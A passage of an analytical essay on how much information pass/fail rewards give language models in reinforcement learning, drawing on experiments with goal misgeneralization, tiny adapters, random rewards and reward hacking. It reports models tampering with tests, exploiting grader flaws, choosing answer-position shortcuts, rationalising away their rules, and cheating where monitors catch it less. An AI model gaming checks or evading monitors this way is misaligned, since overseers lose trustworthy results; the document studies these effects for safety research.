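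At Ord's figure of about 3 bits per token, a 300-word prompt of some 400 tokens carries about 1,200 bits, while the verdict carries one. Most of the prompt's bits describe invoices, so it doesn't reveal 1,200 times as much about the designer as the verdict does. If a dozen companies could plausibly have set the task, identifying the right one takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits, and the prompt may well supply less than that.

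*Forty Questions* (2026) illustrates that how much a channel can carry is only loosely related to how much it reveals about its source. It identifies which of 94 language models gave a set of one-word answers to forty questions, such as "Name a color", 92.5% of the time. Identifying one of 94 models takes only about 6.6 bits, whereas forty words could carry about 400 bits if each came from a list of a thousand equally likely words. Most models give the same answer to most of the questions, so nearly all of the information about the source comes from the few answers where a model differs from the others.

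The same caution applies to long training runs. Ten thousand prompts of this length would contain about 12 million bits, more than twice the ceiling on all the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. But with D for the designer's identity and T₁ to Tₙ for the tasks,

I(D; T₁, …, Tₙ) ≤ H(D),

so if there are only a dozen candidates, the tasks can never reveal more than 3.6 bits about which one it is. Suppose a phrase in the instructions is twice as likely to come from one company as from any of the others. Ten unrelated clues of that strength would multiply the odds in the company's favour by about a thousand. Ten thousand prompts built from the same template repeat a single clue and multiply the odds by two.

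The mix of tasks adds some information. The system can infer little about what the designer plans to sell from one invoice problem, but it can infer more from a run in which a third of the tasks concern invoices. It learns this mix gradually, and the designer can't hide it by cleaning up individual prompts.

### Relying on hidden facts

Even a designer who could clean up the tasks might be unwise to depend on doing so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in 2021, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He considered a system trained to answer questions. Training might produce a system that answers honestly, or one that predicts what a person would say and says that, which he calls the instrumental policy. If the system knew too little about people to predict them, honest answers might be easier to learn.

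Christiano doubts that this would work because he thinks some leakage is inevitable. A system that observes things people have made learns something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and it could use that knowledge to predict their answers. He says moderate amounts of leakage "might be fine", but he would be quite uncomfortable relying on that. He also describes a version of the problem that hiding information can't fix. The system might learn to translate its own picture of the world into a human's, and training it to answer questions already provides enough information to learn the translation. The leak then comes through the training signal itself, although written answers are a much richer signal than pass or fail.

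His more general worry is "security through obscurity", protecting something by keeping its workings secret. It is risky to make safety depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps becoming more capable. Christiano contrasts this with cryptography, where an attacker can know the entire method and still fail without the secret key. A coding grader can have secrets of both kinds. The fact that a checker ignores blank lines is part of the method, and once a system knows it, it can't be made secret again. Test inputs drawn at random for every attempt are closer to a key, since knowing the last set does not help with the next, but they would not protect a flaw in how the checker compares answers, because that flaw is the same for every input.

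A designer would also struggle to confirm that a fact had stayed hidden. One suggestion in the discussion below Christiano's post is to train a model so that a second system, the adversary, can't extract the fact from it. The result is meaningful only if the adversary doesn't already have the fact. This is hard to arrange for facts about human nature, since nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different. It should be easier for a company's name or a rounding rule, which a designer could change from one run to the next.

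Christiano grants that hiding would defeat some of his own arguments for why the instrumental policy is hard to avoid, and says he might return to the idea if other approaches failed. He prefers a method that still works when the system understands both people and its own training. Anyone who relies on scarce reward has to work out which facts must stay secret. A restricted system probably gains little by learning which company built it, but if it learns which mistakes the checker overlooks, it can exploit them in every later task.

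### Who set the task and what gets scored

Defenders of reward's importance can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reply that knowing the designer does not reveal how a given task is scored. A company may use a test suite for one task and a reward model for the next, and the system cannot tell from the company's name which it faces.

Shah and colleagues found a limit of this kind. In one of their grid worlds, a vase stood on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. Alice would have left it intact even if she didn't care about it, so its condition showed nothing about her wishes, and the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it left the vase alone. Sensible background assumptions can therefore sometimes supply information that the state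 of the room does not. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it. The mess does not show how tidy he would like the room to be, and they conclude that information from the environment "cannot completely replace reward supervision".

The gap is likely to be widest for the facts that worry designers most. A loophole in a checker is usually a mistake that the designer may not know about, so even a perfect understanding of the designer's wishes would not reveal it. OpenAI has reported models that reason about how a grader will judge them, and a model that has read about common mistakes in other checkers may guess that this one shares them. But such a guess covers many possible flaws, and only some of them will be present in this checker.

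The invoice task leaves a smaller gap of the same kind. A system might work out the company, the country and the purpose of the program, and know that programmers commonly round half-cents up or to the nearest even cent. If the files don't show which rule the hidden tests use, the system has to pick one and submit its fix.

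## The case that reward tells a system which visible goal is favoured

The files left the rounding rule open, but the verdict on the invoice fix can settle it. The third position starts from cases like this. A task usually suggests many things the designer might want, often without showing which of them affects the score. Because the reward depends on this, a very small signal may be enough to single out one goal among the many the system can already see.

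### Few bits about the right thing

People who accept that reward supplies little information often add that this information is very valuable. Ord noted that much of the text in pretraining is of little use to a learner. Some of the corrections a model receives in pretraining would help it fix programs, but far more are unrelated and can outweigh them. In reinforcement learning, every change to the model depends on how its attempts scored, so nearly all of the information, though there is little of it, is about the score.

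Practitioners report that language models often improve sharply within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and sometimes within ten. They also report that a model tends to improve less when it is trained instead to predict every token of its own successful attempts, even though this method supplies far more information per attempt. Both observations fit this account, but the reports are informal, so they are only suggestive.

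Defenders of this account acknowledge that reward cannot teach a model a language from nothing, because that takes far more bits than the rewards can supply. Reward works when the favoured behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does. The third position needs the same condition, since it assumes that the candidate goals are visible before the first reward. The account also assumes that the score measures what the designer wants. If the checker has a flaw, the same concentrated signal can teach the flaw.

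Improvement alone does not prove that the rewards carried any information. Mao and colleagues found that a model's mathematics could improve even when they gave out rewards at random, as long as the prompt contained a mathematical instruction. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

### Eight possible criteria and three verdicts

Suppose the invoice task leaves the system with eight equally plausible ideas about how the grader works, exactly one of which is right. The system makes three attempts. Attempt A is a short patch in the project's style that rounds correctly and has no comments. Attempt B also rounds correctly, but is long, ignores that style, has explanatory comments and updates the documentation. Attempt C is a few untidy lines that return the expected answers for the visible tests and do nothing for any other invoice. The system explains the lines in a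 comment and admits in a closing note that the real fault remains.

| Possible criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the visible tests | pass | pass | pass |
| Passes the hidden tests | pass | pass | fail |
| Changes few lines | pass | fail | pass |
| Follows the house style | pass | fail | fail |
| Explains the change in comments | fail | pass | pass |
| Updates the documentation | fail | pass | fail |
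| Admits what it left unfixed | fail | fail | pass |
| Asks which rounding rule applies | fail | fail | fail |

Every row has a different pattern, so the system can identify the criterion from the three verdicts. If A passes, four candidates remain. If B also passes, only the visible and the hidden tests remain, and if C then fails, the grader must be using the hidden tests. Each verdict halves the list, so three verdicts are enough to distinguish 2³ = 8 candidates. With 1,024 candidates the system needs ten verdicts, and with a million it needs about twenty.

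Real graders are more complicated than this. If the grader can require any combination of the eight rules, there are 256 possibilities, and telling them apart takes at least eight verdicts. If the grader reverses one verdict in ten at random, a system would need about six verdicts to choose between eight candidates with any confidence. The attempts also have to differ in ways that distinguish the candidates. If every attempt resembled A, they would all pass, and the system could never narrow the candidates to fewer than four.

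The eight candidates need not be equally likely. Suppose that, from what it has read about coding models, the system is 90% sure that hidden tests decide the score and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven. Its uncertainty is then

H₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.47 + 0.28 = 0.75 bits,

where the even list left it with 3. The more the pretrained prior has narrowed the list, the fewer bits the reward has to supply. Scarcity therefore protects least where the model knows most. A designer who lets a system read widely about graders and then limits it to one bit per episode has restricted the signal that the system least needs.

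The same arithmetic also limits the third position. The information in the rewards cannot exceed the uncertainty that the other sources leave:

I(C; R | P, T, A) ≤ H(C | P, T).

A system that is already 90% sure which goal is favoured can act on its best guess and be right nine times in ten without any reward. So reward matters most when the system has a short list of candidate goals but little idea which is right.

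### What training does with the same verdicts

The system in the example draws inferences from its verdicts, whereas a training algorithm only makes behaviour more or less likely according to its score. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each of the three attempts, so that A and B get +⅓ each and C gets −⅔. Training then makes everything in C less likely, including the note in which the system admitted that it had not fixed the fault, even though such notes don't affect this grader's scores. If the notes appear mostly in failed attempts, training will keep discouraging them, and the system will end up acting as though the grader penalised admissions of failure.

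Training also needs far more verdicts than the ideal. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million invented games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, a reliable player should switch to the other tool. The researchers controlled how often the models saw this switch in their training games, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for getting out of the room.

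When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 such decisions in the games, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of success, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. Whether to switch after two failures is a single yes-or-no question, so an ideal learner could have answered it with far fewer groups.

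This is only partly reassuring for a designer who hopes that a system will never find a shortcut. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch. What the models learned also generalised. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The rewards had strengthened a habit that the model already had in outline, "try the other tool when the usual one fails", and the habit carried over to a rule on which switching had never been rewarded.

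If reward mostly strengthens what a model already tends to do, the same reward should have different effects on models with different habits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one for the answer and one for the test. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Of eight ready-made models, only two learned to tamper, while the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, then cheated in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

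The reward in this experiment was the same before and after the examples, and it gave equal credit for successful solving and successful tampering. A model therefore could not learn from it which of the two the designer wanted. The examples made tampering something the model was likely to try, and tampering then earned reward more reliably than solving because the model sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

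### Criteria that always agree

Suppose that two criteria, C₁ and C₂, give the same verdict on every attempt a system makes. By Bayes' rule,

P(C₁ | rewards) / P(C₂ | rewards) = P(C₁) / P(C₂),

because each verdict is equally likely under either criterion. Whatever the system believed about the two before training, it has the same grounds for believing afterwards, whether it has seen ten rewards or ten million. In the eight-criteria example, a system that never tries anything like attempt C can never separate the visible tests from the hidden ones.

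The classic demonstration used small game-playing networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 levels. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

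"Get the coin", "get to the wall" and "go right" had all earned the same reward. To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the part of the system that chose actions had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, although the reward was for getting the coin.

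The effect is easy to miss in the scores because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. That gap may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. More reward from unchanged levels could not have done this. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, after which the agent went to the coin wherever it was placed. The reward rule was the same in all these runs, but reward became informative because an agent that ran past the coin in the changed levels got nothing.

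Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. They then tested the models on questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. Some models, including larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly avoided this. A language model used as a judge classified about 66% of Qwen2.5 3B's answers as reaching the right solution in the reasoning but choosing a wrong option.

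These models had surely read enough to know that a mathematics question asks for the right answer, but they still learned to choose A. A model that solves 82% of the problems earns less reward than one that always picks A, so the rewards favoured the shortcut for any model that made mistakes. A system's own errors can thus make a flawed criterion more rewarding than the one the designer intended.

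*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem goal-environment ambiguity. It proves that if training cannot distinguish two substantially different goals, the resulting agent may competently pursue the wrong one outside training. The proof does not establish which goal a particular agent will adopt, because something other than the reward must determine that.

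In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for the tie-breakers by testing 108 agents, which had learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes, on 276 pairs of objects each. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents that had learned one goal early in training kept valuing its features after a later stage stopped rewarding them. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The tie-breakers are fairly consistent within one set-up, but someone who knew only the rewards could not have predicted them.

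### A reward and the environment it was written for

A designer's choice of reward can also be evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects to use it on lawns and paths, so her reward has no penalty for lava. If the robot takes the reward literally and later encounters lava, it may drive in.

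Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask the robot to infer what the engineer meant. Let *w̃* be the weights in the reward she wrote, *w\** the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. They assume that

P(*w̃* | *w\**, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[*w\** · φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the route that a robot pursuing *w̃* would take through M̃, φ(ξ) records how much dirt, grass, lava and so on lies along it, and β expresses how good the engineer is at choosing rewards. In words, she probably wrote a reward that would produce good behaviour, by her own lights, in the place she was thinking of. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, from the reward she wrote to what she might have wanted.

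When the training environment has no lava, every route contains zero lava, so the engineer's true feelings about lava are multiplied by zero and drop out of the formula. An engineer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would be equally likely to write a reward with no lava penalty, so the missing penalty leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. If the training map had been full of lava, the same missing penalty would have been strong evidence that she didn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people interpret ordinary language in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

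They tested this in a grid world with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Their robot sampled goals the engineer might have had and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It avoided the lava in the simple version, where it could identify each kind of ground. In another version, two sensors agreed on every square in training but not in the test, so the training reward could not show which sensor the engineer relied on. The robot went to the target on which both agreed. The problem is the same as in CoinRun, but this robot handled it cautiously, which depended on its treating the question as still open after training.

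Inverse reward design requires a lot of prior knowledge, including, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the reward the designer chose, the other rewards the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and that the method struggles unless the robot's initial assumptions allow for something close to the true reward. Their robot is also given the whole reward function explicitly, whereas a language model in training is only adjusted using the outputs of such a function.

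The formula still bears on the dispute, because it has no term for what a reward means on its own. The same one-bit reward can settle a question in one environment and provide no information in another. Both rival positions tend to count the bits in reward and task content separately, which misses the cases in which the system needs the task to interpret the reward.

### Is a reward more credible than an instruction?

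Some people go further and argue that a system should trust the reward over anything in the prompt, because training acts on the reward.

Reward has a clear advantage as evidence of the criterion, because the criterion produces the verdict and, apart from marking errors, the verdict always matches it. The invoice prompt forbids edits to the tests folder, but only an attempt that edits the folder can show whether the checker enforces the ban. Designers also have more reason to avoid false rewards than false sentences in a prompt, which do them almost no harm, because false rewards would train the system to do the wrong thing.

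An honest instruction is much more informative than a pass/fail verdict, though. Suppose there are eight equally likely criteria, and prompts name the true one nine times in ten and one of the others at random the rest of the time. A single prompt then cuts the system's uncertainty from 3 bits to 0.75, a reduction of 2.25 bits, which is more than any two verdicts could provide. The system needs the reward only to resolve the uncertainty that remains.

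Instructions can be better evidence than reward of what the designer wants, even when reward is better evidence of the grading criterion. Suppose the designer plainly tells a system not to rewrite the tests, but a patch that rewrites them passes. The pass accurately reflects the criterion but not the designer's wishes. A system that cares about those wishes should rely on the instruction, while a reward-seeking system would rely on the pass.

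How training changes a system's behaviour is a separate question from what the system ought to believe. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used invented documents, example answers and rewards from a judge to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a short constitution that told it to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking these rules. In one experiment, it earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% by then, and about the same rate as the original model by step 120.

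Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The models still had their rules, but the rewards had changed how the models interpreted them.

This is good evidence that reward can override rules, but weaker evidence that the models found reward more credible, because a model that never reads its reward cannot believe or doubt it. Rewards had also helped to instil the constitution, so the experiment compares earlier training with later training. The override was also uneven. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on a set of short written tasks unlike the training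 tasks.

Instructions can also change what a model learns from the behaviour that training reinforces. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on programs that all exploited flaws in their tests, a practice called reward hacking. With some training prompts that openly asked for hacking, the model, when later tested without such a request, wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The model had apparently learned to associate hacking with being asked to hack.

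Those researchers trained the model to copy example solutions, without any reward. In reinforcement learning, developers add a similar request to the training prompt. One version in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reads, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

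## How little reward is enough to change what a model does

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, and the argument for keeping reward information scarce depends on so little information having a small effect. Researchers have tested this by limiting how much of a model training can change and by replacing the pass/fail verdicts with random ones. They have also rewarded models for breaking rules they had been taught, to see how far the effects spread.

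### How small an update can be

Developers can freeze a model's original weights and train only a small add-on, or adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, changes a grid of weights W to

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale, B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it contains only 8,000.

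Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on school and competition mathematics, rewarding each correct answer. The company tried many learning rates for each adapter size and compared the best results with those from training every weight. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full training, within the noise of the experiment. The company avoided Alibaba's Qwen models in this test because Alibaba had pretrained them on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a model learned from the rewards. It did use a Qwen model in a later test on a larger set of harder problems. The model again improved almost identically with small adapters and full training, and in both cases it learned to check its work and abandon failing approaches.

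When the company trained models to copy example texts, small, low-rank adapters learned more slowly once the set of examples exceeded their capacity. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, repeated the reinforcement learning comparison on its own 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, and the rank-1 adapter again kept pace. It compared only the reward during training, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems.

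*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, suggests that the rank-1 result does not measure the scarcity of reward information, although Thinking Machines had predicted the result from that scarcity. Gernitis trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. Some runs had one verdict per attempt, and others had a score for every token, based on how well the token matched a stronger model's choices. If the adapter had to be large enough to hold the reward information, the denser reward should have needed a higher rank. But rank 1 was about as accurate as full training under both rewards, reaching 55.0% against 55.3% with one verdict per attempt and 42.7% against 42.0% with a score for every token.

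The project used only 100 training steps of 16 attempts each and tested on 100 problems, so training with even the densest reward may not have used the full capacity of the smallest adapter. But the project shows that a small adapter can be enough for reasons that have little to do with the reward, such as how much of the skill the model already has.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights to

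W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The grids U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The grids P are random and stay fixed. Training can change only the few numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, about 7,500 school word problems, with a reward for an exactly correct answer. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Each number takes 16 bits, so the 13-number run changed the model by only 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone with the original model and the random grids could rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes. The run made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, which produced about 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. The trained numbers therefore hold at most 208 of the roughly 90,000 bits those rewards could have supplied.

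The size of the gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy on these problems as 76% in one place and as 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from earlier work. The 13 numbers may therefore have raised accuracy by 15 points or by only about three. The gain is clearer on harder tests, after training on competition problems.

| Numbers trained | Competition problems (MATH-500) | Average over six tests |
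|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 numbers achieved 87% of it.

An update this small cannot be a list of memorised answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this observation into guarantees about new problems. The simplest guarantee of this kind applies to an update of *k* bits trained on *n* problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind falls below accuracy on the training problems by at most

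√((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10, or ten percentage points, so whatever the 13 numbers taught the model must have been fairly general. For an update of 6,272 numbers, the bound is more than 2, or 200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Their comparisons between models fit this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones to approach their best performance. Similarly, an ISBN identifies a book in thirteen digits,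 but only someone with access to a library can use it to read the book.

These experiments measure how much training added, but not how much of the skill the model had beforehand. Even so, the amount added is worrying for a designer with secrets, because 208 bits could record the answers to about 200 yes-or-no questions about a grader, such as whether it rounds half-cents up or ignores blank lines. Learning to round from scratch would take far more bits, but a pretrained model already knows how.

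Morris and colleagues found that training on worked solutions was much less effective than reinforcement learning at these sizes. With 13 trained numbers, it reached only 83% on the school problems. They attribute this to the incidental wording in worked solutions, which the training method tries to reproduce along with the useful steps. In reinforcement learning, a verdict correlates over many attempts only with whatever made the answers right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives a similar account, in which reward provides few bits but nearly all of them concern the task. All of these results come from mathematics problems, and Morris and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to other fields.

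### Better mathematics from coin tosses

If the model already has most of the skill, the verdicts may not need to be right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true verdicts. They report that several other uninformative or wrong rewards added 15 to 20 points or more.

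Shao and colleagues attribute much of this to the limit that the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, places on how far each update can move a token's probability. Let *r* be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and suppose the limits on *r* are 0.8 and 1.2. Between these limits, random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel out on average. When *r* is above 1.2, the algorithm discards the upward pushes, so the average push is downward. When *r* is below 0.8, it discards the downward pushes, so the average push is upward.

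A token that starts with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 85% is 102%. But it can fall below the lower limit, where the average push is upward. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. Shao and colleagues identify reasoning in a style like program code as one such habit in Qwen.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

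Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a newly released set of problems, neither model did so. Qwen's pretraining text very probably included many of the test problems, perhaps with solutions. If a memorised answer already has a high probability, the algorithm's bias towards likely tokens would help the model produce it.

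Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards produced unstable training with at most marginal gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's accuracy. The answers had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so instead of pass or fail, the correct reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the model's answer was. The comparison shows that the content of the rewards mattered, but it doesn't show that one bit per attempt would have been enough on these problems.

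Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting point. The Qwen base model did much worse on questions placed in the formatting that chat models use. Wu and colleagues found that training largely restored the accuracy the untrained model had without that formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compare the reported scores with official ones and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

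### Why the starting model matters

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on problems they had generated themselves. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at many points during training. One copy was saved at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. Another was saved after a further 5 billion tokens (about 0.1% more) of more carefully chosen text.

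The researchers trained both copies 16 times each on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the attempts, the later copy's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier copy started at 2.5% and never finished above 9.5%. The difference must therefore have come from the models.

The average gains were smaller than the best run's, however. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so most runs with random rewards achieved little. The best run is still informative for Mao and colleagues, who are interested in what training can reach from a given starting point. But a developer who wanted a better model could not count on getting one from random rewards.

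This experiment also weakens the view that random rewards work simply because a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, since both copies had received the same wrong answers and the same rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates.

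Mao and colleagues also report that two copies of OLMo 2 each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the rewards and starting scores alone.

### What the rewards contributed

In the random-reward runs, a coin toss set the reward independently of the criterion, so the last term of the information equation, I(C; R | P, T, A), was exactly zero. Any improvement came from the pretrained model, the prompt, the training algorithm and luck. On Shao and colleagues' figures, training on true verdicts raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training on coin tosses. A designer therefore cannot use the size of a change in behaviour to estimate how much a system has learned about the grader.

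A reversed reward is 1 minus the correct one, so each can be worked out from the other and both have the same entropy. One bit is enough to specify which of the two a run uses. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the same model, trained on the same problems, improved steadily with the correct reward and collapsed with the reversed one.

Training repeated this bit in verdict after verdict until the model's behaviour changed. This makes the ceiling on the total information in a run less reassuring, because thousands of verdicts can go towards teaching a fact that takes one bit to state. A few hundred informative verdicts could be enough to teach the model a fact the designer wanted to hide, such as whether the checker ignores a certain kind of error.

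These results support parts of all three positions. The coin tosses show that much of what looks like learning from reward was already available from pretraining and the prompt, as people who dismiss reward's importance would expect. The reversed rewards show that a verdict's content can still determine the direction of change, as the third position claims. The defenders of scarcity are right that there is a ceiling on information, and all of these experiments stay within it, but it doesn't limit how much a model's behaviour can change.

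### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

The rewards in those experiments concerned little besides accuracy in mathematics, but a reward can also affect how a model behaves outside its task. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly much more broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which reports this effect after a model learned to cheat in the kind of environments Anthropic uses to train its products.

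If a model rewrites a test so that its program passes and is rewarded for it, the reward fits the lesson "edit this test file", but it also fits "do whatever the checker accepts" and "rules about honesty do not apply here". Which lesson the model's behaviour comes to resemble depends on what it already associates with cheating, and most of those associations come from text.

The effect does not always appear. A 2026 article by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt describes cheating without severe misalignment when reinforcement learning was the only training. Khursheed and colleagues, who took their coding environments from that group, got a similar result with gpt-oss-20b.

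The constitution they had taught to copies of the model forbade harm and the gaming of evaluations. It also required honesty, a preference for six particular cheeses and a preference for America. The original model had neither preference, so these two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked. After training, the copies nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

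The researchers then rewarded the models in coding environments where cheating was possible, and tested them on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution learned to cheat even when the researchers devoted about a quarter of each training step to conversational questions where they rewarded following the constitution, including questions about not gaming a metric.

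All the models became slightly more likely to take harmful actions in a separate test of simulated office scenarios, but severe misalignment across unrelated topics stayed close to zero. In the experiment that rewarded harmful answers, lying about facts increased in the original model but hardly at all in the models with a constitution. The preference for the cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training did not reward breaking any rule. Some of the fading was therefore probably a side effect of further training, with little connection to what the verdicts meant.

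This does not refute the Anthropic result, since the two studies used different models and environments. Khursheed and colleagues studied one model of modest size and trained it on each constitution only once. They used rank-32 adapters for all their training, which is a reminder that a small update can also change a model's conduct.

The rewards could also make misconduct harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues used other language models to monitor transcripts for cheating. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, these monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution than by the original model. The models with a constitution seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. The verdicts contained nothing about monitors, so the difference must have come from how the same kind of reward affected models with different earlier training.

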